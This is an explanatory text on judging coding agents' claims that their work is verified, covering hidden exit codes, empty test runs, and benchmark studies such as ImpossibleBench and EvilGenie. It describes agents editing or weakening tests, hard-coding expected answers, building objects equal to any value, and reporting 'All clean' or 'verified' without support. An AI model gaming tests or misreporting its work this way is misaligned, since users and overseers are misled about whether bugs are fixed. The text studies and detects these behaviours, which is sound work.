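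A *linter* is a program that looks for errors and style problems in code without running it. In one session, an agent ran a linter called Biome and kept only the output lines containing "Checked." The one remaining line read "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean."

That line shows that Biome ran and changed nothing, but Biome can print the same summary below a list of problems, so the files may still have needed changes. Later validation found a formatting error. Yang and colleagues don't establish that the filter removed a message about this error in the original run, and the shortened output isn't enough to tell whether it did. The log entry is accurate but contains too little information to support "clean".

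A filter like this can also hide a failing exit code, just as `tail` can. Both work through a *pipeline*, a chain of commands in which a vertical bar sends the output of one to the next. An agent might filter Biome's output like this:

`biome check | grep Checked`

The command `grep` searches for text and returns 0 if it finds a match. So the 0 from this pipeline means that the word "Checked" appeared, whatever Biome's own exit code was. In Bash, a widely used shell, the setting `set -o pipefail` makes a pipeline return the code of the last command in it that failed, or 0 if none did. Other ways of joining commands can hide a failure even with that setting. `pytest; echo finished` returns the code of `echo`, and `pytest || true` returns 0 whether or not the tests pass.

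A run that selects no tests is another source of empty success. Agents often run only the tests whose names match a pattern, to save time, and a misspelt pattern may match nothing. Test runners treat this differently:

| Test runner | Exit code if no test matches |
|---|---|
| pytest | 5, which it reserves for this situation |
| Python's built-in `unittest` | 5 since Python 3.12, and 0 in earlier versions |
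| Go's `go test` | 0, with a note that there were no tests to run |

The two problems can combine. Suppose the agent runs `pytest -k leapday | tail -3`, but the test's name contains `leap_day`. Pytest selects no tests and exits with code 5, but `tail` prints the last lines and exits with code 0, so the log records success. The output still shows 212 tests deselected, so a reader who looks at the count will notice that no tests ran.

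Sometimes the testing tool is at fault. Gao reproduced a known bug in Catch2, a test framework for C++. A run with an unexpected exception correctly returned exit code 1, but the same program returned 0 when Gao turned on an option to print successful assertions as well. The corrected version of Catch2 returned 1 either way. Gao also tested a helper script that runs JavaScript tests through a program called npm. When npm was missing, the script could print "all tests clean" without having run a single test, so the message and the exit code showed only that the script had reached its end.

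### When "verified" counts as supported

*Knowing When to Stop* applies the requirements of version and place to an agent's own claim that it verified its work. In its experiments, agents were given repair tasks that something outside their control, such as a read-only folder, could block. An agent ended each job by filling in a short form with a `verified` field, which it could set to true or false. The paper counts "true" as supported only if the agent ran a relevant check on the delivered code in the real project folder and the check succeeded.

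The folder requirement matters when an agent can't edit the project. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in sqlparse, a Python library, but lacked permission to change the source files. Among other workarounds, it edited a throwaway copy. Tests on that copy could have passed while the project the user would receive stayed unchanged.

Under this rule, entry 5 would not support a `verified` flag on the leap-day fix, because entry 6 came later. The rule applies even to harmless edits, such as a corrected comment. That is stricter than the definition of relevance requires, but it means the reader doesn't have to judge each edit, and the agent can satisfy it by running the tests again.

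If an agent sets `verified` to true without running anything, the flag is unsupported even if the patch later passes every hidden test. *Knowing When to Stop* therefore scores the flag separately from the patch.

The rule was hard to apply to existing logs. In the main experiment, agents set the flag to true in 5,674 of the runs eligible for the audit. The audit found support for 37 of these flags, contradicted 17 and left 5,620 unresolved. The share of false flags could therefore be anywhere from 0.3% to 99.35%, which is too wide a range to be useful. A smaller follow-up used the model Qwen3-Coder 30B on 149 tasks with no obstacle. With the ordinary harness, 14 runs (about 9%) had a flag without the required support, and one was unclear. An AI assistant made these judgements, and no independent human reviewer checked them.

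Some agents in the main experiment handled a mismatch of conditions well. In nine runs where a package that the project needed was missing, GPT-5.6 Terra tested the code in isolation or with a substitute for the package, then set the flag to true. In eight of the nine reports, it told the user about the missing package, which the true-or-false field could not record.

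## Tests that pass because the tests were changed

In entry 4 of the leap-day log, the agent edited `test_dates.py` and changed the failing assertion. Suppose the assertion originally read

`assert parse("2024-02-29") == date(2024, 2, 29)`

After the first edit, the parser no longer crashed but returned 1 March, so the test still failed in entry 3. The agent then changed the test's expected date to 1 March. The test now requires the wrong date, and entry 5 records 212 passes.

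The original and changed test suites have 211 tests in common and differ in one. If the new code passes the changed suite, it also passes those 211 tests in the original, as long as the edit didn't change anything those tests also use. But this doesn't show whether the code would pass the original version of the edited test. If the agent had replaced that test with `assert True`, any parser would pass it.

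The leap-day log supports a stronger conclusion. The agent didn't change the parser between entries 3 and 5, so both runs tested the same version of `dates.py`. If the same code always gives the same result, the original assertion would have failed in entry 5 too, and the test passed only because the agent edited it. The agent didn't test its edit in entry 6, so the log doesn't show whether the delivered parser would pass the original test.

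A reader who opens only the entries that the report cites sees an edit to the parser, a full pass and a push. The suite had 212 tests both before and after entry 4, so the count doesn't reveal the problem, and "All 212 tests pass" is true of the run in entry 5. The problem is visible only in entries 3 and 4, which the report doesn't cite.

### Kinds of change and their traces

*Test-oracle tampering* is the name that *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by the Qwen team, gives to changes in whatever decides the correct result, such as assertions, skip markers and stored outputs. It treats changes to the machinery that selects and runs the tests as a separate category. Sorted by the traces they leave, the changes fall into six kinds:

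| Kind of change | Leap-day example | Trace in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted test | The agent removes the leap-day test | Removed lines, and 211 tests instead of 212 |
| Skip marker | The agent adds `@pytest.mark.skip` above the test | An added line, and "211 passed, 1 skipped" |
| Weakened assertion | The test now requires only that the result is a date | Changed lines, with 212 passes as before |
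| Changed expected value | The test now requires 1 March | Changed lines, with 212 passes as before |
| Replaced component | The test calls a mock instead of the real parser | Added lines that set up the mock, with 212 passes as before |
| Altered test settings | The runner's settings exclude the leap-day test | An edit to a settings file or an extra option in the command, and usually a lower count |

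Deleted and skipped tests are the easiest to notice because they change the test counts, although an agent that deletes one test and adds another leaves the total unchanged. Pytest also has an `xfail` marker for tests that the developers expect to fail. A failing test with this marker appears in the output as "xfailed", and the exit code stays at 0.

A reviewer can spot a weakened assertion only by reading the edit itself, and it can look much like a real check. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, lists several assertions that can never fail. One compares a value with itself, another is `assert result or not result`, and a third is inside code that catches any error and ignores it.

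Some tests store the expected result outside the test file. A *snapshot* test, for example, compares the program's output with a saved copy of earlier output. Several test runners can replace the saved copies on request. In Jest, a JavaScript test runner, the option is `--updateSnapshot`. If an agent uses it, the log contains no edit to a test, only what looks like an ordinary test run that passed. An agent can also change a test with a shell command such as `sed`, which edits text, and the harness will record that as a command. A reader who searches the log only for file edits will miss both kinds of change.

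It is safer to compare the test files, snapshots and settings in the starting version with those in the delivered version, because this shows the net change no matter which tool made it. The comparison misses edits the agent undid before committing and options it typed into a single command, so the reader still has to check the command that produced the cited run.

A new mock or skip condition often has an ordinary purpose. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of the commits in which agents changed tests added mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits. Within the same repositories, the figures were 36% and 28%. These figures don't measure how often a mock replaced the code that the test was supposed to check. *The Verification Horizon* also describes an agent working on the web browser qutebrowser that planned to add a marker to skip certain tests on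 versions of the Qt toolkit without the relevant feature. The condition may be sensible, but the new feature would go untested on a machine with one of those versions.

### Legitimate changes

Tests can become outdated when requirements change. If the user decides that the importer should store leap-day birthdays as 1 March, the agent should replace the old assertion. Removing a feature can also make its tests pointless. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) summarises an older study of six Java programs, in which developers deleted tests that failed after a change more often than they repaired them, usually because the code under test no longer existed.

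The old test may also have required the buggy behavior. *FrogNano* gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for mathematics. One test required that computing the minimum of no numbers raise an error. The official fix removes that error, so every correct fix fails the old test. An agent that won't change the test has to leave either the bug or a failing test suite.

Finally, if the user asked for tests, the agent may write ones that leave the old suite intact but add very little to it. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes test-writing tasks, checks agents' tests by running them on deliberately broken code. In one task, the benchmark replaced the whole body of an email-processing function with a statement that returns 0. GPT-5.4 had written a test for messages the program had already seen, for which the correct return value is also 0. All three of the test's assertions passed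 on the broken function.

Agents can also err by leaving a test unchanged. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which three coding agents repaired tests in response to failures. The agents did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked the updated behaviour.

### A rule for judging a changed test

Whether an edit to a test destroys evidence depends on the requirement behind the test. For each old check that the agent removed or altered, a reader can take three steps:

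1. State what the old check required.
2. Look for a reason, independent of the agent's new code, why that requirement is wrong or no longer applies. The user's request, a written specification or the calendar can supply one. The fact that the new code returns something else can't.
3. Compare the new check with the correct requirement. It should be at least as strict as the old check about everything the old check got right.

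If the edit passes steps 2 and 3, passing the new test counts as evidence, as it would for any other test. If there is a clear reason to keep the old requirement, passing the new test is no evidence that the code meets that requirement. If nothing establishes what the software should do, passing the new test shows only that the code meets the agent's own interpretation of the requirement, and the claim remains undetermined until someone decides.

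*FrogNano* uses a quicker version of this check on benchmarks, reading the official fix to see whether it makes the new assertion true. A bug that has just been fixed for the first time has no official fix to compare against, so step 2 requires some other independent reason.

Applied to different versions of entry 4, the rule gives these results:

| What the agent did in entry 4 | Independent reason | What the later pass shows |
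|---|---|---|
| Changed the expected date from 29 February to 1 March | None | The parser returns the wrong date |
| Made the same change after the user asked to store leap days as 1 March | The user's request | The parser meets the new requirement on that date |
| Corrected a mistyped expected date from 28 to 29 February | The calendar | The parser returns the right date for that input |
| Required any date instead of 29 February | None | The crash has stopped, but the date may be wrong |
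| Skipped the test because a library was missing | A reason not to run it there, but not to drop the requirement | Nothing about leap days |
| Moved the test unchanged to another file | None needed | The same as before the move |
| Kept the test and added one for 29 February 2000 | The calendar | The parser handles two leap days instead of one |

Even the first row leaves some evidence. The parser no longer crashes, and the log shows exactly what it does instead.

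The rule is about evidence, not permission. A user may forbid all edits to tests, perhaps because another team maintains them. If an agent corrects the mistyped date anyway, it has disobeyed, but the test's later pass is still good evidence about the parser. This distinction matters when researchers count every forbidden edit as cheating.

### A correct fix with a rewritten test

A changed test doesn't mean that the fix is wrong. SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark that gives agents recent bugs from real projects, includes a task from conan, a package manager for C and C++. The blogger agnitripathi reports in *Your coding agent can cheat on its tests* that an agent fixed the conan bug correctly but also rewrote the unit test to match its own implementation. The benchmark recorded an ordinary success. Before grading, it restores the project's own version of the test files it uses, discarding the agent's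 changes to them.

If this account is accurate, the agent's claim was true, but the agent had undermined its own evidence for it. A test written to match the code passes whether the code is right or wrong, so a pass is almost no evidence of a fix. The evidence for the fix came from the benchmark's run, which isn't in the agent's log. A user with only the log would have had to call the claim undetermined.

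The description of the grading is credible. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for the original SWE-bench, which grades new code with tests from the pull request that resolved the issue. The account of the conan run rests on a single blog post with no task number and no link to the run. The post's author also built *shipready*, the tool that flagged the edit, which gets its verdicts by sending the agent's log to a Claude model. However, the author reports checking the flag against the agent's actual changes, which is better evidence than the model's verdict.

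The word "cheat" in the post's title may also be too strong. If SWE-bench-Live takes its tests from the original pull request, as SWE-bench does, the human developers probably changed the same test file when they fixed the bug, and a correct fix may have required some edit there. According to the post, the agent's new test only confirmed the agent's own assumption. That would fail the second step of the rule, but the post doesn't show the changed lines. The conan run is therefore a useful illustration but weak evidence about agents. The post's wider finding, that three of four successful runs had edited test files, is also weak evidence because all four runs came from one agent.

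Restoring the graded files doesn't undo every change. *FrogNano* notes that an agent's edits to other test files remain in place during grading and can hide damage to existing behaviour. Outside a benchmark, usually nobody restores any files. If, in entry 7, the agent commits a test that requires 1 March, the next developer who repairs the parser will see that test fail and may conclude that the repair is wrong.

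### Tasks that only cheating can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents tamper with tests by giving them tests they can't pass honestly. It takes 349 issues from SWE-bench Verified and alters the tests to conflict with the written task. The "one-off" version changes a single expected value, and the "conflicting" version adds an assertion that contradicts an existing one. The benchmark includes an altered suite only if it fails both with the official fix and with no fix.

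Agents were told to put the written task first, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were flawed. They could still edit the test files and had several attempts, with feedback on which tests had failed. Any pass means the agent took a forbidden shortcut, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. o3 cheated on 49% of the conflicting tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 on 50%. The rates were much lower on contest problems, where the agent writes a single function. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off version of these.

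When Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on the conflicting tasks, they edited the tests in more than 79% of cases. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. Some recognised the test's input and returned whatever the test expected, and some counted the calls to a function so that the same input could produce a different output the second time. GPT-5 once built an object that counted as equal to any text, which satisfied two contradictory assertions. None of these three methods changes a test file, so a reader who checks only for edited tests would miss them.

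Hiding the tests from agents reduced cheating almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, unaltered tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented edits and restored performance on the original tasks. This worked well for Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing the tests, and less well for models that cheated in other ways.

Other conditions mattered too:

- **A way out.** When agents could hand a flawed task to a human, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1 changed much less.
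- **Wording.** On conflicting contest problems, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, the difference was only between 66% and 54%.
- **Repeated attempts.** Allowing several submissions raised the average rate on conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

Not every cheat in this experiment hid a bug. In one task, the benchmark had altered a test to require that copying a scikit-learn object replace a class stored inside it with a different class. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the assertion and correctly explained in a comment that the class should stay the same, which in effect undid the benchmark's alteration. The agent broke an explicit instruction, which is a real problem, but its test was a better check than the one it replaced. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) raise the same objection in *EvilGenie* and call such corrections arguably desirable.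 The 76% therefore measures willingness to break a rule under pressure and overstates how often a changed test conceals a faulty fix.

These models are also more than a year old. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds no consistent relation between a model's ability and how often it cheats. Stronger models generally cheated more in *ImpossibleBench*, though newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. SpecBench found that stronger models cheated less overall. In June 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had run on its software tasks with the same harness.

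The methods also seem to be shifting. Rogero cites an audit by Cursor, which makes a code editor, of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. An auditing model judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. This makes the benchmark score misleading, but the tests stay intact and a copied official fix will normally work. An edited assertion is a bigger risk for someone who wants to know whether a bug is gone.

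### Three ways of detecting shortcuts

*EvilGenie* (Gabor and colleagues, first released in November 2025) tests agents on 154 hard programming-contest problems, most of which they can solve honestly. For each problem, the agent had a folder with the problem statement, a solution file, some test cases and a script that ran them, and it could edit all of these. In nine problems the tests were faulty, for example because they accepted only one of several correct answers.

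On the other 145 problems, Codex with GPT-5 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4 never changed the test files. Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro changed the testing script once. It also deleted the script in five runs (one passage in the paper gives six), apparently to tidy up after the tests had passed. On the nine faulty problems, Codex wrote expected answers directly into its code in four cases, Claude Code in three and Gemini CLI in two, all without editing a test file.

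Gabor and colleagues compared three methods of detection:

| Method | What it examines | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| File-edit detection | Whether the agent changed or deleted the test files | It flagged Gemini's edit and deletions, and every one of those solutions was correct |
| Held-out tests | Whether the solution passes cases the agent hasn't seen | 14 solutions passed only the visible cases: 10 used shortcuts and 4 were honest attempts |
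| Language-model judge | The problem statement and the solution file | On the 145 sound problems, GPT-5 missed no known case and raised one false alarm |

The methods detect different things, and Gemini's edit to the test script is the best example. After its first test run failed, Gemini attributed the failure to the script's handling of input and output, rewrote that part, and also removed the time limit. Its solution also passes the original script, so the solution was correct, but the last test run couldn't establish that. This makes the case a better-documented counterpart to the conan run. Held-out tests would have found nothing wrong. The judge couldn't have detected the edit, because its prompt contained the solution but not the script. Only file-edit detection could show that the agent's last run had used a different test.

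Held-out tests also missed some shortcuts. Claude Code wrote three solutions that returned guesses for some inputs and still passed every visible and hidden case. The judge's record is impressive, but it is based on only 12 confirmed shortcuts in small programs. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, similar judges caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on contest problems and 42% to 65% of those in full repositories.

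The May 2026 revision of *EvilGenie* adds newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. It finds no clear trend in shortcuts over time across all developers. Anthropic's reasoning models took fewer shortcuts with each release, though Gabor and colleagues can't rule out that the behaviour has merely shifted to harder problems.

### Test edits in ordinary work

In *EvilGenie*, any edit to the test files was suspicious because the task gave the agent no reason to make one. In ordinary programming, the task can give the agent a reason to edit tests. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (October 2026) ran Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode on small web applications, with three consecutive tasks for each application. The main experiment produced 504 valid steps, each consisting of one task by one agent. The agents edited test files in 445 steps (88%), as expected, because the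 tasks asked for new tests.

Dhuri therefore used a narrower screen with three warning signs: assertion lines removed from an existing test file, an added skip marker, and a version of the code that passed the agent's test suite but failed the repository's original tests. The screen flagged 45 steps, in which agents had removed 101 assertion lines. It found neither of the other two signs, so the removals weren't hiding a failure of the original tests.

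That is the most direct evidence available on recent agents, but it is narrow. Dhuri built the 20 repositories, whose main files have only 57 to 123 lines, and in most conditions the agents passed well over 90% of the hidden tests, so they rarely faced a test they couldn't satisfy. The 504 steps came from 168 sequences of related tasks, so they aren't independent. By a standard approximation, zero events in 168 independent trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8%, and that limit applies only to jobs like these.

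The study also shows how a new test can mislead without any tampering. Dhuri gave some runs a file of general coding rules, including one that certain requests must carry a key to prevent duplicates. Codex applied the rule to requests the tasks hadn't mentioned and wrote tests to match. In 11 steps, Codex reported that the work was finished and its tests passed, but the code failed more than half of Dhuri's hidden tests. One of these reports truthfully added that the existing tests were unchanged. Codex's reading of the rules was defensible, but the hidden tests were based on a different one. Because Codex wrote both the code and the new tests from its own reading, the passing tests couldn't show which reading was right.

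Milanese and colleagues provide a much larger sample from real projects. They compared 18,375 pull requests with signs of agent involvement and 95,759 without, all merged into 391 Java repositories between January 2025 and April 2026. Their statistical models compare the two groups within each repository and allow for the size of the change. An *odds ratio* below 1 means that the agent-supported group did something less often:

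| Change to tests | Odds ratio, agent-supported against human-authored |
|---|---|
| Added tests | 1.50 to 1.58 |
| Modified existing tests | 0.70 to 0.76 |
| Deleted tests | 0.51 to 0.77 |

If people modified existing tests in 30% of comparable pull requests, for example, an odds ratio of 0.73 would mean that agent-supported pull requests did so about 24% of the time. When agent-supported pull requests did modify tests, they were more likely to add assertions, with an odds ratio of 1.31.

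This doesn't show that agents weaken fewer tests, because the counts of modified tests don't separate corrected expected values from weakened ones. Reviewers may also have caught bad changes before the merge. Agents may have left some outdated tests unchanged because they still passed, which would be a fault. The human-authored group probably also includes some agent work that left no trace.

### How the findings fit together

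A cheating rate of 76% is compatible with a screen that finds no hidden failures, because that rate applies only to tasks an agent has no honest way to pass. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent gets stuck on 2% of its ordinary jobs and tampers with the tests in half of those. It would pass by tampering on only 1% of its jobs, but its cheating rate on *ImpossibleBench* would be around 50%. The results in *EvilGenie* follow the same pattern. Codex and Gemini CLI rarely took shortcuts on sound problems but often did on the nine with faulty tests, where they hard-coded answers rather than changing the tests.

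The studies also differ in what they count. *ImpossibleBench* counts forbidden passes, some of which involve corrected tests. Milanese and colleagues count changes of every kind. Most of Dhuri's 445 edits did what the tasks asked, so an edit to a test file is a poor warning sign by itself. A reader who distrusted every log containing one would have rejected nearly nine in ten of Dhuri's steps.

The order of events is more informative. In the leap-day log, a test failed after an attempted fix, the agent edited the failing assertion but not the parser, and the next run passed. An agent that is stuck on a test and can edit it is in much the same position as the agents in *ImpossibleBench*. The sequence identifies the edit to examine, but it doesn't prove tampering, because correcting a mistyped date in the test would produce the same sequence. Until the reader knows why the expected date changed,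 the 212 passes in entry 5 are no reason to believe that the parser handles 29 February correctly.

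## Extra runs that separate a real fix from an apparent one

The leap-day log doesn't show whether the agent fixed the bug, but running a few more commands could. The parser has two relevant versions, the old code from before entry 2 and the new code the agent delivered. The tests also have two versions, original and changed. That gives four possible runs, and the log contains only one.

### Old and new code, original and changed tests

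Suppose that in entry 4 the agent loosened the assertion so that the test accepts any date instead of requiring 29 February. Two hypotheses then fit the log. Either entry 6 completed the repair and the delivered parser returns 29 February, or the agent only weakened the test and the parser still returns 1 March.

| | Original test (requires 29 February) | Changed test (accepts any date) |
|---|---|---|
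| **Old code** | Fails either way. In the log as entry 1 | Fails either way, because the parser crashes. Not in the log |
| **New code, as delivered** | Passes if the fix is real, fails if the agent only weakened the test. Not in the log | Passes either way. Not in the log |

Only running the original test on the new code can distinguish the hypotheses. To do this, a reader can put `test_dates.py` from the starting commit next to the delivered `dates.py` and run the test. The runs in entries 3 and 5 don't fill the bottom row, because they tested the parser before the change in entry 6, which may have repaired it.

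Running the changed test on the old code shows whether it can detect the bug. A test reduced to `assert True` would pass even on the crashing parser.

The table assumes that the original test required the right date, which the reader has to confirm independently.

### Checks that would have passed anyway

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, measured how often agents rely on checks that can't detect the bug. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 110 repair tasks and recorded each check it made after its first edit to the program. They then repeated the check on the buggy code and on the developers' official fix, carrying over the agent's test files but not its repair. The 2,548 passing checks that they could compare fell into four groups:

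| Result on the buggy code | Result on the official fix | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | 1,007 (39.5%) |
| Fails | Fails | 370 (14.5%) |
| Passes | Passes | 1,141 (44.8%) |
| Passes | Fails | 30 (1.2%) |

46% of the passing checks would have passed without any repair, though most of these are still useful as regression tests. More seriously, in 23.8% of ordinary runs, the agent submitted a patch after passing only checks that could not have detected the bug.

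The bug must also be the reason the test fails on the old code. If a new test imports a function that the agent's patch added, it will fail on the old code with an import error, even if it doesn't test for the bug. Xu and Wu exclude such cases.

They also tried telling the agent, each time a check passed, whether that check also passed on the buggy code. With this information, 13.6% of runs ended without a check that could detect the bug, compared with 21.4% when the agent got a general reminder to consider the evidence. The extra runs gave the reader better evidence but barely changed the share of tasks solved. In a smaller trial with GPT-5.6 Terra, telling the agent the result from the buggy code brought no improvement over the reminder.

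Running a failing test on the old code can also check an agent's claim that it didn't cause the failure. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on extending software features in stages. Agents ended 367 stages with a failing test of their own, and in 321 of them they called the failure unrelated or pre-existing. They had first run the test on the code from the start of the stage in only 23 of those 321.

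### Rerunning the delivered version in a clean environment

A test result can depend on what the agent left on its machine, such as a package it installed by hand, an uncommitted file or a stored result from an earlier run. A clean rerun avoids this by copying the delivered commit into a fresh environment, installing only what the project lists as required, and running the tests there. For the leap-day fix, this would fill the gap in the evidence left by entry 6. It would also reveal whether the agent forgot to commit a repair to `dates.py`.

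*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* reran the agents' own test commands on 2,945 patches that had solved their benchmark tasks. For 450 of them (15%), the command didn't pass reliably. Those patches had passed the benchmark's tests, so a failed rerun is weak evidence against a fix until someone knows why it failed.

Sometimes the bug is in the program that reruns the tests. In an experiment for *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), Sion and April used a program that called every test function without arguments, so any test that needed arguments failed even on correct code. This mistake accounted for 282 of the 323 tests they had counted as invalid. They discovered it after a coding agent refused to change its code in response to the failures.

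Rerunning the tests in a clean environment won't expose a weakened test, because it will pass there too. The user's machine may also differ from both the agent's machine and the clean environment.

### Undoing the fix

A reader can check whether the agent's change stopped the crash by undoing only that change in the delivered version and running the original test. If the crash returns, and disappears again when the change is restored, the change stopped it.

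Entry 1 already shows the old code failing, but only under the conditions at the start of the session. The agent may since have fetched a colleague's repair or upgraded a library. Undoing only the claimed fix at the end of the session keeps those other changes in place, so they can't explain any difference between runs with and without it.

This check tests whether the agent's edit stopped the crash, not whether the edit is a good fix. If the agent only caught the exception and returned nothing, undoing that edit also brings the crash back. If the crash doesn't return, the edit may still have been enough to stop it, as in the earlier case of two independent repairs.

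The same method works on parts of a patch. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* undoes parts of larger patches while the agent's tests keep passing, to find edits that the fix didn't need. But the result depends on the tests. If the only leap-day test uses 2024, it would still pass without the rule for years divisible by 400, and someone would wrongly conclude that the rule was unnecessary.

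### Repeating runs for intermittent failures

Suppose a nightly import fails at random in 10% of runs. The agent changes something, and the next 20 runs succeed. If the bug is still there and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failure is

(1 − 0.1)²⁰ ≈ 0.12

So an unrepaired bug would stay hidden about 12% of the time. In general, a failure with probability p stays absent from n runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives the number of runs needed:

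| Failure rate if the bug remains | Runs for at most a 5% chance of missing it | Runs for at most a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |

The 12% is the probability of seeing 20 clean runs if the bug is still there. The probability that the bug is still there after 20 clean runs also depends on how likely the fix was to work. If 70% of such fixes are correct and a correct fix never fails, that probability is 0.3 × 0.12 / (0.3 × 0.12 + 0.7), or about 5%.

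The calculation requires a reliable failure rate for the old code. One failure in ten runs doesn't establish a rate of 10%, because the true rate could be far lower. Running the old code many times first, under the same conditions as the new code, gives a better estimate. A failure that occurs only on a busy server may never appear on an idle laptop, however often the test runs there.

Random failures also complicate comparisons between versions. Wu and colleagues report that PatchDiff, the audit that compared agents' patches with official fixes, ran each version 20 times and recorded a difference if one version passed every time and the other failed at least once. If a test failed at random in 10% of runs on both versions, the audit would still record a difference about 21% of the time.

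### Planting small faults

*Mutation testing* checks whether a test suite would notice a mistake. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. The altered copies are called *mutants*, and the tests *kill* a mutant if at least one of them fails. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) defines the resulting score as

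mutation score = killed mutants / non-equivalent mutants

An *equivalent* mutant behaves exactly like the original program, so no test can detect it. For example, changing `year % 400 == 0` to `year % 400 <= 0` has no effect, because the remainder is never negative. Deleting the rule for years divisible by 400 does change the program's behavior, so if all 212 leap-day tests still pass, none of them checks that rule and the suite needs a test for 29 February 2000.

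According to *Where Does the Budget Go?* (2026), mutation scores correlate well with the detection of real faults. But mutation testing measures the quality of the tests, not the fix. A test that wrongly requires 1 March will kill any mutant that returns another date, so a suite can score highly even if it checks for the wrong result. Small automatic edits also don't resemble every real mistake. In Sion and April's experiment, an agent's own tests had a median mutation score of 95% but missed about 15% of the faults the researchers had planted separately. The deliberately wrong patches in SWE-ABS more closely resemble an agent's actual mistakes.

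*TestSuiteBench* (2026) had agents write test suites from specifications and checked them against 12,130 mutants. The best model's suite killed 54%, and combining the suites from all three models raised that only to 59%. These mutants are harder to kill than usual because the benchmark aimed for ones that only one test in its own suite could kill.

### Comparing with a reference program

If another program already gives the right answers, its outputs can replace hand-written assertions. Python's standard `datetime` module supports every date from year 1 to year 9999, about 3.65 million dates. A short script could write each date as text, pass it to the parser and compare the result with the original date. This would check every leap day in that range, provided that `datetime` is right. The comparison is weaker if the parser uses `datetime` too, because an error in the module would affect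 both results.

The old version of the program can serve as a reference for behaviour that shouldn't change. After a leap-day fix, the old and new parsers should differ on 29 February and agree on every other valid date. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by agents, generates tests for the changed lines, runs them on both the old and new code, and records every input that produces different outputs.

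When a patch behaves differently from the reference fix, a person still has to judge whether the patch is wrong. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier audit in which generated tests flagged 16 of 257 patches that researchers had labelled correct. Ten of those labels were wrong. The other six were false alarms, some caused by an invalid input or a flaw in the reference itself. Audits that compare patches with an official fix also overstate what a user could discover before that fix exists.

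### SWEPatchTest

A test that fails on the buggy code and passes on the official fix may still be poor at telling whether other patches are correct. To measure this, Lu, Wang and colleagues released the benchmark *SWEPatchTest* in October 2026. It has 619 tasks in ten programming languages, with 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches by coding agents, according to each task's official tests. That averages about 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches per task.

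For each task, an agent writes a test suite for the reported bug. The benchmark runs the unchanged suite on clean copies of the buggy code, the official fix and every patch. To succeed fully, the suite must reproduce the bug, accept every correct patch and reject every incorrect one. Lu and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and agent, including these four:

| Model | Reproduced the bug | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Full success |
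|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

In one example, the web server Caddy failed to start if its `default_bind` setting listed more than one address. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test that failed on the buggy code and passed on the official fix. But unlike the official tests, it did not check the order of the addresses, so an incorrect patch passed. It also required an error when the setting was empty, so a correct patch failed. Neither point is in the bug report, so it is debatable whether the agent's test or the official label was wrong.

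The 9.2% is a harsh measure because a single mistake among more than a hundred patches counts as failure. Lu and colleagues also removed the bugs that agents could easily reproduce. For judging a single patch, the middle columns are more useful. Suppose a patch has a 70% chance of being correct. With GPT-5.6 Sol's averages, a pass would raise that to about 91%, while a failure would lower it only to about 57%. Failures are weak evidence here because these tests reject half of the correct patches. *TestPrism* (2026) found the same weakness in 286 failed attempts at test writing. Half of them contained faulty checks, more than the 35% that missed relevant cases.

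These estimates apply to tests and patches from different sessions. They may be too generous when one agent writes both.

### When the fix and the test share a misunderstanding

Suppose the agent believes that no year ending in 00 is a leap year. It writes a parser that rejects 29 February 2000 with a clear error message, then adds a test requiring that message. The old parser crashes and fails the test, and the new one passes. Undoing the fix makes the test fail again, repeated runs all pass, and the test catches any mutant that accepts the date. None of these results reveals the mistake, because the test is based on the same false belief. Comparing the parser's output with that of `datetime`, which accepts the date, would reveal it.

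Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, studied how seeing faulty code affects the tests a model writes. They collected faulty solutions to programming tasks and had five language models write tests for them. Tests written from the task description in a new session detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code. In related trials where the model saw the code, asking it to reason step by step or check its own tests didn't remove the disadvantage. The tasks were short, and most of the models were small.

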